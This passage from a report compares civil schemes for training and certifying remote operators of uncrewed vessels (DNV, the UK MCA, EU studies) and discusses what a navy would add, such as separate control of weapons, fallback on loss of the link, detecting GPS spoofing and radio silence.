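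No court or treaty has settled whether a remote watch is lawful, but it probably is when the operator can see and hear enough and is paying attention. It is hard to defend when the link is down and no system on board is keeping a lookout. Operators therefore have to be trained to recognise when the lookout has lapsed. A frozen picture, a fogged lens or a failed microphone is a navigational problem as well as a technical fault, and the operator should slow the boat, move it to safer water or ask a nearby ship to keep watch on its behalf.

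### DNV's standard and the British scheme

The classification society DNV worked with the Norwegian Maritime Authority, a university and two companies to write one of the more detailed standards for remote operators. *Competence of remote control centre operators* (2021) sets out baseline skills for people who monitor and control vessels from shore. Neurohr and colleagues summarise its subjects as communication, navigation, machinery and cargo. Ship Technology also lists emergency handling, managing people and resources in the centre, working with automation, and speaking to other ships and authorities on the vessel's behalf. A standards catalogue now lists the 2021 edition as inactive, so a navy would need to check for a newer one.

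A companion document covers the certificate. According to DNV's *Supporting remote control operations in shipping*, the two documents together provide a framework for training, assessing and certifying operators. Candidates build competence and then take an examination, and a certification body issues the certificate. The scheme also covers recertification and has separate notations for particular kinds of operation. DNV assesses each case and may accept documented experience from other industries in place of some of its usual requirements, so a drone pilot who has never worked at sea could enter the scheme.

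The UK has stricter entry requirements for remote operators. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* extends the certificate requirements for crewed workboats to remote operators of small vessels. Operators who use the international distress and safety radio system also need a radio certificate.

In June 2025 the Maritime and Coastguard Agency added a scheme specifically for remote work, which its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* describes as a voluntary pilot. The scheme covers uncrewed vessels under 24 metres and 500 gross tonnage, which would include craft the size of a GARC or the SP-48 if they were British and civilian. The agency's *Remote Operator Certification Framework* (2025) divides operators into an operational level, for keeping a watch, and a management level. Candidates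 at either level must already hold a suitable certificate for workboats, merchant ships or fishing vessels.

Candidates then take an approved course and receive a certificate of proficiency, which allows them to keep a remote watch once their employer has trained them on the vessel and the centre. While they work, they complete the tasks in a training record book. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's template for the book includes a statement from a master that the candidate is suitable and a confirmation from the company. After completing the book, candidates can take the management course.

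| Skill | Scheme | How a candidate shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, navigation, machinery, cargo, emergencies, teamwork and working with automation | DNV | An examination by a certification body |
| Seamanship and the COLREGs | UK | An existing certificate for crewed vessels |
| Distress and safety radio | UK | A radio certificate |
| Keeping a remote watch | UK | An approved course, then tasks at work and a master's statement |
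| Managing remote operations | UK | Experience at work, then a second course |
| Handling a particular vessel from a particular centre | UK | The employer's own training |

The last row covers the kind of knowledge that the McCain's helmsman lacked. The British scheme rightly requires more than a general certificate, but it leaves the specific knowledge to employers, who may test it thoroughly or hardly at all.

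Under the British scheme, a certificate expires unless the operator works at least 400 hours on at least 50 days in five years and takes a refresher course. This minimum averages ten days a year, but the work need not be spread out, so an operator could do all 50 days in the first three months and then none for more than four years. The rule also counts hours on duty, not takeovers. Operators who fall short can apply for recertification, with a new assessment, if they have worked 300 hours over 40 days in the previous five years.

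Jung, Harre and colleagues (2023) set out competence tables for the EU's maritime safety agency in *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres*. The study covers a small container ship, a ferry and a bulk carrier, and uses STCW as the basis for a catalogue of skills and for a basic and an advanced curriculum. A navy could use the catalogue as a checklist, though none of the three ships is much like a fast patrol boat.

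### Attendance and demonstrated performance

The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* argues that remote operators should prove their competence "through evidence rather than course completion alone". The skills it lists are supervising from a distance, diagnosing anomalies, taking over in an emergency, interpreting the COLREGs, communicating between ship and shore, understanding data and cyber risks, and coordinating with other people. It recommends testing these skills in simulator exercises that include faulty sensors, delayed links, several vessels and emergency handovers.

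This is a recommendation, not an experimental finding. Nobody has compared the accident records of operators who passed a performance test with those of operators who only attended a course. The idea is not new to shipping, since IMO's *Adoption of the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping Code* refers to standards of competence "required to be demonstrated" by candidates for certificates. The risk is that new schemes for remote operators will require less than the old ones. The British scheme issues its operational certificate after the course and collects evidence from work afterwards. Its sample certificate states that the holder has successfully completed a number of hours of a named course.

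One experiment in the review shows why attendance can be a misleading measure of competence. In it, 82.5 percent of cadets and 66.6 percent of experienced navigators said they trusted the automation only slightly. Yet many still trusted compromised systems in their first simulations, partly because they assumed the instructors had set up the simulator properly. These trainees would have passed a written test despite trusting systems they knew they shouldn't.

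But a performance test can mislead too, especially if it is short. A candidate who handles only four takeovers in five correctly has an 80 percent chance of passing a test with one takeover, a 33 percent chance of getting through five in a row, and an 11 percent chance of getting through ten. A candidate who handles 99 in a hundred correctly still has about a 90 percent chance of getting through all ten. One successful takeover in front of an examiner therefore proves little, and a navy that adopts the review's advice has to pay for enough simulator time to get meaningful results.

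Courses also cover material that an examination can only sample. An examiner can't stage every kind of encounter in the COLREGs, so candidates still need to study them all. The review's argument is sound only as an objection to relying on courses alone. A course can be a condition for taking the test, but it should not replace the test.

### What a navy would have to add

A navy could adopt much of the civil material unchanged. The COLREGs are the same for everyone, so STCW's standard for knowing them would suit a naval operator, as would civil training in marine radio. The code's rules on command would also transfer well. Making one named person responsible for each vessel at any moment would leave no doubt about who was keeping the lookout when a USV sails with a strike group. Requiring the person in command to be on board whenever people are aboard would protect sailors who ride a medium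 USV into harbour.

Separate weapons training, which US policy already requires, is not enough. On an armed boat, one station may control the steering while another has the authority to fire. An operator who takes over the helm to avoid a fishing boat must not gain control of the weapon by accident, or take it from someone who is using it. The civil rule that only one place has control would have to apply to each function separately, and candidates would have to show that they can tell who controls each one.

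The code expects a ship that can no longer operate within its limits to enter a "fallback state", a planned condition such as stopping that avoids harm to people and other ships. Stopping suits a cargo ship with a broken antenna, but an enemy who knows that a USV stops when it loses its link can jam the link and capture the boat. A navy may therefore prefer a boat that withdraws towards friendly ships, provided that its software can avoid traffic on the way. Operators need to know which response they have set.

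Deception is harder to notice than jamming because the screen keeps working. The code calls for authenticated data between ship and shore, but someone can still send the boat false satellite positions or fill the area with AIS signals from ships that don't exist. If an enemy shifts the boat's apparent position by one metre a second, its position on the chart will be 600 metres off after ten minutes, although no single update looks odd. An examiner could introduce this drift in a simulator and fail candidates who wait for an alarm instead of comparing the chart with the radar range to a headland.

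Radio silence is the military practice that conflicts most directly with civil standards. Civil operators are expected to keep a steady connection and talk to other ships, whereas a warship may switch off its radar and limit its transmissions so that an enemy can't find it. A USV that reports only every 15 minutes travels two and a half nautical miles between reports at 10 knots, and its operator cannot keep a lookout in the meantime. Rule 5 of the COLREGs, which requires a proper lookout, still applies during peacetime exercises, and the COLREGs allow departures only when necessary to avoid immediate danger. A navy therefore has to decide where its boats may go silent, such as in an area it has cleared of traffic, and what on the boat will keep the lookout. The operator's test should include refusing to go silent when a ferry is crossing the area.
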